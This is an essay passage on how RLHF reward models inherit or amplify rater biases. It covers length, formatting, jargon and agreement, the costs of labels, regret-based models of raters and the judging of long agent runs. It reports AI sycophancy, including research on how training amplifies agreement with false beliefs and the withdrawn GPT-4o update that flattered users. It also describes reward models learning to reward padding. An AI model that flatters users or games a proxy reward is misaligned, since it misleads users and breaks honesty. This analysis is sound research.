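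Separating padding from content requires holding the content fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with grade-school maths problems, whose answers can be short or long and still be correct. Its verbose correct answers average 477 words. The test counts a preference for length as a bias only when verbosity alone leads the reward model to prefer an incorrect answer.

Raters also seem to like formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These were ordinary responses that may also have differed in accuracy or detail, so the percentages cannot show that the list or the jargon caused the choice.

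### Agreement with the user

People may also favour responses that agree with them. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues (2024), which found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. Under light training, the model agrees more often when responses that agree score higher on average than responses that correct the user. The researchers show how a bias towards agreement in raters' comparisons produces this difference in scores.

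Average scores can mislead when training is heavier. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing responses score 0, and the tenth is unusually appealing and scores 2. Corrections score higher on average, so a developer who checked only averages would conclude that this reward model discourages sycophancy. Suppose also that the model starts by agreeing half the time. Training at τ = 0.5 lowers that to 46%, but training at τ = 0.25 raises it to 85%, because the weaker penalty lets the model concentrate on the few responses with the highest scores.

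The starting model's certainty also matters. If agreeing responses score 0.2 points higher and τ is 0.1, a model that starts out agreeing half the time ends up agreeing 88% of the time, while one that starts at 1% reaches only 7%.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on several models and datasets, and in some tests added bias to the preference data. Higher scores for agreement were common and predicted the direction in which behaviour changed. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but experiments with added bias don't measure how biased real raters are.

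The best-known public case involves users more than paid raters. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, after users complained that it flattered them excessively. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users rate answers to their own questions, so they have more reason to enjoy agreement than paid raters, who compare answers to someone else's questions. The case therefore shows that training on approval can produce flattery in a widely used product, but it gives little evidence of how often paid raters reward flattery.

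### What the reward model adds

A reward model that prefers long answers may have learned this preference from raters or developed it during training. To find out which, researchers have to show the same pairs of answers to both people and reward models.

Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited version.

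| Who judged | All improving edits | Improving edits that shortened the summary |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.1% | 76.4% |
| Largest reward model tested | 82.8% | 62.6% |

Over all the edits, the reward model was almost as accurate as people. When an improvement made the summary shorter, people's accuracy fell by 8 percentage points and the reward model's by 20. As a rough estimate, then, less than half of the reward model's drop came from people's judgments. Even that part may not reflect a preference for longer summaries, because improvements that shortened a summary may have been harder to notice.

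In a broader comparison, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, such as length, jargon or flattery, and then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions carried any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

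The models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Some of these conflicts are due to chance, because a majority of three people is a noisy standard. If each person had a 70% chance of choosing the better version, the majority would choose the worse one 22% of the time, and even a perfect reward model would conflict with it that often. But random noise alone does not explain why the conflicts differed so much between features.

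The reward models conflicted with people only about 15% of the time on lists and similar formatting. Raters had favoured structured responses in the training data, and the people in the experiment liked them too, so the reward models seem to have learned this preference from the raters. On jargon and vague claims, the reward models conflicted with people more than half the time. The training data showed only a slight preference for jargon (54.4%), but the reward models developed a much stronger one, which the people in the experiment did not share. Some of the conflict may reflect a difference between the two groups, because the people in the experiment were not the raters who labelled the training data.

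The results for flattery are harder to interpret. People and the reward models both chose the flattering version about half the time, while the language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. If the flattery made a response worse, careful raters should have chosen it less than half the time, so 50% does not prove that people were immune to it. With only 100 pairs, the true rate could also be about 10 points higher or lower.

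These comparisons show limits to what even a perfect model of raters could achieve. If raters reward only information, and longer answers usually contain more of it, a reward model that cannot check facts may learn to use length as a substitute, even though no rater has made a mistake. A workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, names unreliable annotators as a major reason why reward models put length and agreement ahead of factual correctness, and proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula for how reliable each label is likely to be. That could reduce a preference that reward models inherit from raters, but it would do much less about the preference for jargon if reward models mostly developed that themselves.

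## The cost of labels

Human judgments are expensive, and modeling raters requires paying for extra data, such as several opinions on the same pair of responses or a test of each rater on questions with known answers. If that money would be better spent on new comparisons, treating every rater as a noisy oracle is the economical choice. The founding papers contain parts of this argument, but none applies it to rater models.

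### What a comparison costs

Comparisons were cheap in 2017. When Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games, contractors answered the average query in 3 to 5 seconds. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Renting a computer for the day of training cost about $25. Their reward model had already cut the need for human feedback by a factor of about 1,000, and they wrote that reducing it further would bring diminishing returns because computing cost about as much as labeling.

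A better rater model could have saved very little of that money. Even if it had made human labels as useful as the error-free simulated ones, the researchers would have needed only about 40% fewer of them. That is 2,200 fewer labels per game, which would have saved about $16 per game, or $112 for all seven. In 2017, then, labels were too cheap for a rater model to be worth the effort, which is nearly the opposite of the scarcity argument.

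Judgments about language were slower because raters had to read. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of raters' time to collect their training set for summaries, and about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. To compare RLHF fairly with ordinary fine-tuning, they would have needed raters to spend as much time writing example summaries, which they could not afford.

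*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by searching the web and quoting what it finds. The raters, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree, had to judge whether each answer's sources supported its claims. A comparison took about ten minutes.

| Project | Time per comparison | Comparisons | Raters' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, one Atari game | 3 to 5 seconds | 5,500 | About 5 hours |
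| Stiennon and colleagues | About 2 minutes or more | 64,832 | Thousands of hours |
| Nakano and colleagues | About 10 minutes | 21,548 | About 3,600 hours |

The two-minute figure assumes at least 2,000 hours in total, and the 3,600 hours come from multiplying the number of comparisons by ten minutes.

In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues also say that only one contractor labelled most comparisons "for cost reasons", and that more labels would have helped to show where contractors disagreed. But they point out that the data and computing for the whole project cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3. The reinforcement learning run for their largest model used less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3.

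OpenAI could probably have paid for second and third labels on the same comparison if anyone had made a strong case for them, so "cost reasons" must mean that the researchers saw better uses for the money. Whether they were right depends on how much another label on an already labeled comparison is worth compared with a first label on a new one.

### Three opinions or three comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons improved a model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size improved it by about 1.8 points. A developer could therefore gain more accuracy by doubling the model's size than by paying for twice as many comparisons.

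With the same budget, they could have collected three labels per pair for only a third as many pairs. By their trend, losing those log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings in the number of pairs would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points.

Collecting several labels per comparison would have given the researchers better labels. Where enough raters had judged the same pairs in the training data, taking the most common of three answers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually collected one label per comparison, "to maximize label throughput".

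The 5-point gain can't be compared directly with the 1.7-point loss, because the gain is measured on the labels and the loss is measured on a reward model, which already averages out some of the mistakes in its labels.

A rough calculation puts the two on the same footing. Raters agreed with one another 72% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard and each rater independently makes a mistake with probability e, then

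(1 − e)² + e² = 0.72,

which gives an e of about 17%. The majority of three raters is wrong with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 7.5%. If the researchers also made mistakes 17% of the time, they should have agreed with the majority on 78% of pairs, which is very close to the 77% they observed.

The prediction depends on the assumption that all pairs are equally hard. If instead 44% of pairs were so obvious that everyone agreed, and the other 56% were coin tosses, raters would still agree with each other 72% of the time. But a majority vote would not help, and its agreement with the researchers would stay at 72%. The observed figure is much closer to the prediction for independent mistakes on equally hard pairs. This suggests that many of the raters' mistakes on these summaries would average out, although the check could not reveal a taste that raters and researchers shared.

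Random mistakes at rate e multiply the number of labels a developer needs by about 1/(1 − 2e)², as the earlier calculation showed for close contests. This factor is 2.3 for single labels with 17% mistakes and 1.4 for majority labels with 7.5%. One pair with a majority label is therefore worth about 1.6 pairs with single labels, but it costs as much as three. The ratio never rises above 2.25 at any error rate, so by this measure it is always better to label three new pairs once each than to label one pair three times.

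This supports Stiennon and colleagues' choice, as long as the reward model can pool what it learns from similar pairs. To confirm it, someone would have to train two reward models on sets of labels that cost the same, one with votes and one without.

New comparisons helped Nakano and colleagues even more. Doubling the number of comparisons improved their reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 points, while doubling its parameters improved it by only about 0.4, though they call the trends for model size noisier. Based on their figures, cutting the number of pairs to a third would have lowered accuracy by about 2.9 points. Comparisons and parameters rank in opposite orders in the two projects, so neither trend is a general law, but in both projects a single label on each pair looks like the better use of the labeling budget.

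### What a rater model would have needed

As long as developers recorded who gave each label, they could have built a rater model by estimating a β for each rater. They would not have needed a second label for any pair, because the same reward model scores every response.

Suppose two raters each judge 300 pairs of responses whose reward-model scores differ by 1.5 points. One rater picks the higher-scoring response 95% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 2. The other picks it 68% of the time, for a β of about 0.5. Chance typically moves these rates by only 1 to 3 percentage points, so the developer can easily tell the two raters apart. In practice, the developer would have to estimate the scores and the βs together during training, which makes the estimates less precise.

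These projects hired people in a way that suited this method. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors and kept the team small to communicate closely with people who did the task full-time. Estimating a β for each contractor would have added about 40 numbers to a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The WebGPT project had 56 contractors, and the five most active provided about half the data. If comparisons followed the same split, the other 51 judged an average of about 210 each, which is enough for a rough estimate of each person's β.

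Developers had even paid for different raters to answer the same questions. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10% to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. Nakano and colleagues had every rater answer about 100 comparisons that the researchers had also answered, which would have taken each rater about 17 hours. Both groups used these answers to monitor how well raters agreed with one another and with the researchers.

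A β for each rater would also have had some variation to capture. In the summarization project, raters' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. That range reflects differences between comparisons as well as between raters, and it doesn't show how much fitting a β for each rater would have improved the reward model. But the price of labels can hardly explain why nobody tried fitting one.

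Modeling each rater's biases would have been far more expensive. To measure how much a rater overvalues long answers, a developer needs pairs for which someone without that bias has identified the better answer. With 400 such pairs, chance typically moves the measured error rate by up to 2.5 percentage points. At ten minutes per pair, experts would need about 67 hours to judge all 400.

If WebGPT's raters had divided these 400 pairs among themselves, the work would have taken another 67 hours, and the developers could have estimated the pool's average bias. Added to the earlier hours, that is about 4% of the time the project spent on comparisons. To estimate each person's bias separately, all 56 raters would have had to judge all 400 pairs. That would have taken more than 3,700 hours, slightly more than the project spent on all its comparisons.

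Cost is therefore a good explanation for why developers didn't build cognitive models of individual raters. It is a much weaker explanation for why they ignored biases that the whole pool might share, and it barely explains why they left out reliability weights.

Developers had already paid for some of the data they would have needed, even for cognitive models. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to write down their interpretation of each summary before reading the original post, to expose ambiguities the raters might otherwise have missed. These notes show how a rater understood a summary, which is the kind of belief a cognitive model is meant to represent.

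In their full procedure, Nakano and colleagues asked raters to judge how trustworthy each source was, mark how relevant each claim was and how well the sources supported it, and compare the answers on several criteria before giving an overall preference. For most of the project, they required every step in only a tenth of the comparisons and let raters skip everything but the overall preference in the rest.

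The researchers then trained the reward model on the overall preference alone, without distinguishing "much better" from "better". They also tried training it to predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

That result is only weak evidence against rater models. The reward model learned to predict the annotations as additional outputs, but it did not use them to explain why the rater preferred an answer. A rater model could have used them that way, for instance by giving less weight to a preference when the rater had marked the preferred answer's main claim as unsupported. Nakano and colleagues still considered the annotations promising for further research.

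### Choosing which comparisons to buy

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers typically have the language model write several responses to each prompt, pick two at random, and send them to raters. If the price of labels were the main constraint, developers would presumably choose more carefully which comparisons to pay for.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried to choose more useful pairs of clips for people to compare. They trained three reward models, generated ten times as many pairs as they needed, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

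*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies older methods from experimental design to the problem. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the information in one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater prefers A. This is 0.25 when raters are evenly split, 0.10 when A leads by 2 points, and 0.02 when A leads by 4, so labeling a lopsided comparison is wasteful because the developer already knows the answer.

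A close comparison reveals more about what raters value when the two responses differ more in the features that the reward model uses to score them. Two nearly identical responses split raters evenly, but comparing them reveals little. Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimal design, which considers both how evenly raters would split and how much the features differ. It looks for the set of comparisons that would most precisely determine the weights in the reward model's last layer.

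One study tested eight ways of choosing which comparisons to label, using three language models and two datasets. D-optimal design and a variant that also accounts for earlier labels did best, and their results varied less from run to run. Both worked better when the researchers collected labels in small batches and retrained the reward model after each batch.

Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, but working in small batches can leave raters waiting for their next questions. Scheid and colleagues consider it impractical to wait for raters' answers before choosing the next pair, so they propose a method for choosing all the pairs in advance. They also prove a limit on how much worse the fitted reward model's top-scoring response can be than the best one, assuming that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

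These methods reduce the number of labels needed by relying more heavily on the noisy-oracle assumption. Close comparisons are the most informative if raters make only random errors, but they are also the easiest for a shared bias to reverse. The length bonus in the earlier example reversed a gap of 0.3 points but could not have reversed a gap of 2. A developer who seeks out close comparisons may therefore buy more labels that are wrong because of a bias the raters share.

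The experiments by Shen and colleagues could not reveal this problem, because an existing reward model supplied both the labels and the standard for judging the results.

### Labels from language models

In 2025, Shen and colleagues studied ways to reduce the number of human labels needed, but they used a reward model as the rater because human labels were too expensive. They tested eight selection methods with three language models and two datasets, repeating each combination five times, for a total of 240 training runs. At 1,000 labels per run, they would have needed 240,000 human labels, nearly four times as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected.

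*Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021), an early price comparison, shows why developers would look for a substitute for human labels. It put the price of human labels at $0.11 per 50 tokens of text and estimated that labels from GPT-3 were more than ten times cheaper on average. These were labels for ordinary language tasks, not comparisons of responses. The estimate left out the cost of selecting people and of designing prompts for GPT-3. Human labels often cost more than $0.11 per 50 tokens, because several people label each example or the task requires experts.

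At the same rate, one person's judgment of two 500-token answers would cost $2.20. Scheid and colleagues say that preference datasets usually contain 1,000 to 100,000 labelled pairs, so the labels would cost $2,200 to $220,000. The upper figure would be a serious obstacle for most university groups, but a minor expense for a company that trains the largest language models. Hiring specialists could raise the cost considerably. If they took ten minutes per comparison, as WebGPT's raters did, 100,000 comparisons would take almost 17,000 hours.

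Datasets can also look larger than the number of judgments that went into them. Ouyang and colleagues had prompts for about 33,000 rankings, which expand into 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many responses raters ranked per prompt.

Language models also change the cost of estimating reliability. *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* describes one strategy in which GPT-3 labels everything and people correct the labels with the lowest confidence scores. This applies a simple rater model to a machine, and it needs no additional labels because GPT-3 gives a confidence score with each answer.

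If a language model's label costs a tenth as much as a person's, a developer can buy three model labels for each pair at 30% of the price of one human label. But if all three come from the same model, they will probably share its biases, such as a preference for flattering answers.

Developers then use a small number of expensive human labels to check a large, cheap dataset. A careless rater does more damage in a check of 400 comparisons than in a training set of 64,000, so it is more valuable to know who is careless. A perfect rater model could have saved $16 on an Atari game in 2017, but that figure is a poor basis for estimating the model's value in such a check.

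## Judging a whole response instead of watching someone plan

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to learn what people value by inferring their goals from their actions. It requires a model of how a person plans, because two people with the same goal may act differently if one of them is misinformed or easily tempted. A rater who compares two finished answers isn't carrying out a plan, so a developer might conclude that no such model is necessary. This argument doesn't appear in the founding papers, but it would link the kind of judgments they used to their lack of a rater model.

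### One walk, several preferences

Researchers in this field usually assumed that people plan perfectly, apart from random noise in their actions. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) objected that people also make systematic mistakes. Someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit, and a model could predict the smoking well without identifying what the person values.

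Their simulated people choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(α × U), where U is the total reward they expect to follow and α plays the same role as β in the rater formulas. False beliefs about the world and hyperbolic discounting can both distort U. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 and steps of one day, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, they switch to the $100. Sophisticated planners anticipate this change and plan around it, but naive planners don't.

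In one example, Alice walks through a small grid world with two identical donut stores, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. She takes the shortest path towards the cafe, but it leads past the farther donut store, and she ends up eating donuts instead. If she had simply wanted donuts, she could have gone to the nearer store.

Temptation could explain her walk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that donuts give Alice 10 points on arrival and −8 one step later, while the cafe gives her 4 points at each of those times. The cafe is worth 8 points in total and donuts 2. At the start, the nearer donut store is 4 steps away, the farther one 5, and the cafe 8. With k = 1, the cafe is then worth 4/9 + 4/10, or 0.84, to her and the nearer donut store 10/5 − 8/6, or 0.67, so she heads for the cafe. When she is one step from the farther donut store and four from the cafe, donuts are worth 2.33 and the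 cafe 1.47, so she gives in.

This explanation works only if the cafe is worth between about 6.3 and 12.7 points in total. Below that range, Alice would go straight to the nearer donut store, and above it she would resist temptation. Other explanations also fit the same walk.

| Explanation | What Alice likes best | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | The cafe | She is impatient and doesn't foresee it |
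| False belief | Donuts | She doesn't know that the nearer store is open |
| Plain preference | The farther store's donuts | The two stores are not equally good |
| Noise | Unclear | She often acts at random |

Evans and colleagues infer preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise together, by calculating how probable the observed walk would be under each combination of values. They also asked people to explain the walk. People who knew nothing else about Alice mostly mentioned false beliefs or plain preferences, but temptation was the favoured explanation among people who had seen her go to the cafe twice before and knew she had accurate information.

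In a final test, a simulated person ate donuts on two of three walks and took a detour to the cafe on the third. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The model with biases gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe. Of 50 human judges, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is only weak evidence that people reason as the model does.

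### One score at the end of the text

Christiano and colleagues had a practical reason for not using inverse reinforcement learning in 2017. People can't always demonstrate the behaviour they want. For example, they can't show a robot with many joints and an inhuman body how to move, but they can recognise good movement when they see it. Developers of language models do collect example answers as demonstrations, but they train the model to imitate these answers without inferring what the writer was trying to achieve.

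The raters of 2017 still judged behaviour over time, and the reward model had to infer which moments of a clip had earned their approval. The researchers also had to choose a clip length. Raters needed a while just to understand a short clip, and for longer clips their rating time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this proportional growth held.

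Most of this structure disappeared when developers turned to text. Stiennon and colleagues gave the language model a single reward at the end of each summary. They set the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count, to 1, so the reward counted fully however long the summary was. The language model still chose its words one at a time, but the rater saw only the finished text. Developers no longer had to model how far ahead a person looks or what might tempt them on the way, so hyperbolic discounting no longer applied.

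### Judging is a process too

False belief, the other bias in the grid world, affects raters just as much as planners. A rater who thinks Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa will tend to prefer the answer that names him, even if they read both answers carefully.

A rater comparing two long answers also has to decide what to read first, which claims to check and when to stop. Stiennon and colleagues kept only raters who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers, so their raters had a reason to hurry. Reading order can affect what people notice, which is why the researchers had raters interpret each summary before seeing the post it summarized.

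Such a process can produce a shared error when raters don't check facts. Suppose answer B contains a false claim that makes it 2 points worse, and would otherwise be 1 point better than answer A. Raters who check the claim choose A 73% of the time, and raters who don't check it choose B 73% of the time. If 30% check, A gets just 41% of the votes. A rater model could represent this with one extra number, the probability that a rater checks.

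That number would be hard to estimate from votes alone. A vote for B looks the same whether the rater missed the false claim, didn't mind it, or clicked the wrong button. Alice's walk was ambiguous too, but five moves, each in one of four directions, can carry up to 10 bits of information, while a choice between two answers carries at most one.

The absence of planning therefore removes only one part of the cognitive model developers would need, and finished responses give them little evidence for fitting the rest. They would need other records, such as which sources a rater opened or how long the rater spent on each answer, and even then they might not be able to learn people's biases from data.

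### Judging decisions instead of rewards

People may not judge even short clips by adding up rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call this sum the partial return and object that it ignores how a clip begins and ends. In one example, a car is still speeding towards a brick wall when the clip ends. In another, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the scrape carries a penalty, but the researchers expect most people to prefer the second.

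They propose that people judge how far behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. Write V for the total reward that an ideal decision-maker could still collect from a given situation. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V(start) − (reward collected + V(end)),

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

Suppose a robot is 5 steps from its goal and loses 1 point with every step. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips collect −2 points, so partial return predicts that raters will split evenly. Clip A has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and clip B has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of raters will choose A. When luck affects the results, the full formula scores each decision by its expected outcome, so buying a lottery ticket can count as a bad decision even if the ticket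 wins.

To test the model, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. The van gains 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and most moves carry a small penalty. After removing participants who seemed not to understand the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The last column below converts each model's average loss into the probability the model typically assigned to the choice a person made.

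| Model of the choice | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model described people's preferences better than the partial return model, though neither predicted individual choices well. With about 90 preferences or fewer, reward functions learned under the regret model more often led to near-optimal driving, but with about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had even collected some of the preferences solely to improve the results for partial return, because without them it performed worse than random driving.

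Raters in the 2017 experiments may have judged progress as well as results. Christiano and colleagues found that, in the Atari racing game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars. The resulting agent did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score, because random exploration rarely led to a successful pass.

A rater who follows the regret model is still a noisy oracle, who makes the same logistic errors but also has to know the best possible outcome from every situation. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people will be worse at recognising good decisions in fields where they have less expertise.

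### Conversations with several turns

The two models can make identical predictions for a single answer. Both responses start from the same prompt, so V(start) cancels. If the exchange then ends, there is no later reward, so V(end) is zero and only the reward for the response remains.

The models can make different predictions about a conversation. Suppose a user asks a vague question. Response A makes a guess that is worth 3 points and ends the conversation. Response B asks what the user meant, which is worth nothing in itself but leads to an answer worth 5 points. A rater who judges only the reply on the screen chooses A 95% of the time, and a rater who judges the decision chooses B 88% of the time.

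Developers of chat models have trained each reply to maximise its own score, as if nothing came after it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, call this "an unexplained decision", because rewards in a task with many steps are supposed to add up. They show that it makes sense if raters judge decisions. The fitted score is then negative regret, which already accounts for later consequences, so the model should choose the reply with the highest score at each turn. Developers could keep the same code and change only their interpretation of the score. This may help explain why a formula that describes people poorly has worked so well.

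The interpretation would matter more if developers added up scores over a whole conversation. Comparisons of single replies don't determine where zero lies on the scale, and an extra point for every reply would encourage a language model to prolong the conversation. Knox and colleagues tested adding up such scores in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, with simulated raters who judged by regret. Performance differed from choosing the highest-scoring action in only 75 runs, but they warn that mistakenly adding up the scores often creates an arbitrary bias towards ending a task or keeping it going.

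Later researchers have used the regret model to train agents on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes one such method, contrastive preference learning, but adds that partial return remains appealing because it is simpler and more research builds on it.

In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) use a version of the regret model to fine-tune robots. Judging every movement would be laborious, so a person compares two whole runs, and the researchers assume that each step of the preferred run is probably better than the corresponding step of the other. One judgment of two 100-step runs becomes 100 comparisons, although the rater may have disliked only one movement.

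### Long agent runs

Language models now also work as agents, which complete tasks in many steps by running commands or operating a computer. Someone who evaluates an agent has to judge decisions the agent made, often without seeing the better alternatives.

People usually agree on whether an agent's run succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of graduate students gave the same verdict on 89% to 99% of computer-use runs, depending on the agent. Finding the decision that caused a failure is much harder. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of students picked the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart.

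*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports better agreement on the critical step, with κ (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) at 0.91 on one set of tasks and 0.67 on a set of coding tasks. But the coding figure excludes 24 of 110 runs because no two of the three annotators picked the same step. People may be able to tell which of two runs is better without locating the mistake, but these results make it risky to assume they can judge the quality of every decision.

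Long runs also take a long time to judge. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) needed about 20 to 30 minutes per run to check errors that language models had flagged, while those for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) needed 8 to 12 minutes. For *OSReward* (2026), three people labeled each computer-use run, which took roughly 800 hours in total, including reviewing disagreements. At 25 minutes per run, judging as many pairs of runs as Stiennon and colleagues had pairs of summaries would take about 54,000 hours.

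Raters may not watch everything they are asked to judge. *Video2World* (2026) had people compare videos of scenes that coding agents had built, and its software could confirm that a video had played but not that the rater had paid attention. *BigCodeArena* (2025) gave users a more active role by letting them run the code that models wrote. It collected 14,000 conversations, including 4,700 in which users compared models over several turns.

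Many researchers now have language models do part of the judging. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for coding runs, and two people independently reviewed each failed run. They agreed closely (κ between 0.78 and 0.94), but starting from the same draft may have raised their agreement. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a panel of three language models scored each run, and people checked only a sample of the resulting preferences. *AgentLens* (2026) also used a language model to compare runs, one aspect at a time. A rater model for these preferences would have to account for the language model's biases as well as people's.

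For some coding tasks, a program can replace the rater. In *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025), a run whose final code passes its tests always beats one whose code fails. The researchers still use the Bradley-Terry formula, although the program doesn't make the random errors that the formula describes. Pass-or-fail verdicts also don't show which of two successful runs was better. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, found that comparing agents by success alone produced ties in roughly 75% of cases, and that considering the timing of progress reduced this to roughly 35%.

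*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) estimates the quality of individual decisions without asking experts to judge them. The researchers look for attempts at the same task that begin the same way and then split when the agent makes different decisions. V(start) is the same for both branches, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the difference in regret. This estimate is rough because the agent's later work also affects the outcome and may be far from ideal, so the researchers keep only the splits where the outcome clearly follows from the decision.

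## Preference for general methods over hand-built models of people

Anyone who builds a rater model has to decide how strongly length sways raters, for example, or how often they check a fact. Many machine-learning researchers distrust such decisions. In their experience, hand-built knowledge helps for a while, but then a larger network trained on more data outperforms it. A developer who shares this view would expect a bigger reward model to help more than a theory of the rater would.

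### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research. He argues that general methods that can use more computation win in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation were fixed, so they build in what they know about the problem. This always helps at first, but then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who relied on general methods and more computation instead.

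In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

Sutton says that human knowledge and computation tend to conflict in practice, though they don't have to, because time spent on one is taken from the other and because built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale. He also thinks that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build methods that can discover this complexity instead of trying to write it down. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019).

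A developer who applied Sutton's lesson to raters would reason that hand-built knowledge is less effective than computation, and that because a cognitive model of a rater is hand-built knowledge, enlarging the reward model is better. Sutton's essay doesn't discuss reward models or human feedback. He warns against building in knowledge of the task, such as chess strategy, whereas a rater model describes the people who supply the training signal.

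In Sutton's examples, researchers could tell which method worked better because a chess program wins or loses and a speech recogniser gets the word right or wrong. A larger reward model, however, gets better at predicting what raters choose, so if raters prefer padded answers, it gives padding a higher score.

### What Christiano wrote in 2015

The first of the founding papers came out well before Sutton's essay, and none of the four gives a preference for general methods as a reason for leaving out a rater model, so this explanation is a reconstruction. The closest support comes from neighbouring research by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), who write in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that "in the era of deep learning" researchers naturally suggest avoiding mathematical models of human behaviour and relying on data instead. Researchers who studied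 reward learning in 2019 were evidently familiar with this attitude, but that doesn't show that it guided the developers of RLHF.

Christiano, lead author on the 2017 paper, had already published a different view in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He asked whether a computer with unlimited power and a complete table of what a person would do after seeing any sequence of events could work out, even roughly, what that person wants. He called this the easy version of the problem because it assumes no limits on data or computing, and he thought it was still wide open.

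Perfectly predicting a person's behaviour lets a machine imitate that person but not outperform them. To do that, it has to know which of the person's actions were mistakes, so Christiano called the model of human error "the main affair". He doubted that such a model would be any easier to write down than a complete description of human behaviour. Ordinary machine learning couldn't supply the model either, because it rewards accurate prediction of all behaviour, including mistakes.

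Christiano thought that developers would need an error model and that more data and computation alone wouldn't provide one. This is close to the reverse of the argument from the bitter lesson, which implies that more data and computation would make such a model unnecessary.

He also wrote that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains where people behave more or less rationally, such as driving, but probably not for designing a city. Judging two-second clips of a simulated robot is a narrow domain, and the 2017 paper used a very simple error model, a 10% chance of a random answer. The paper doesn't connect the two, but if the narrow domain was the reason for the simple model, that reason became weaker as developers moved from robots to summaries and then to answers on any subject.

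### Good predictions and wrong values

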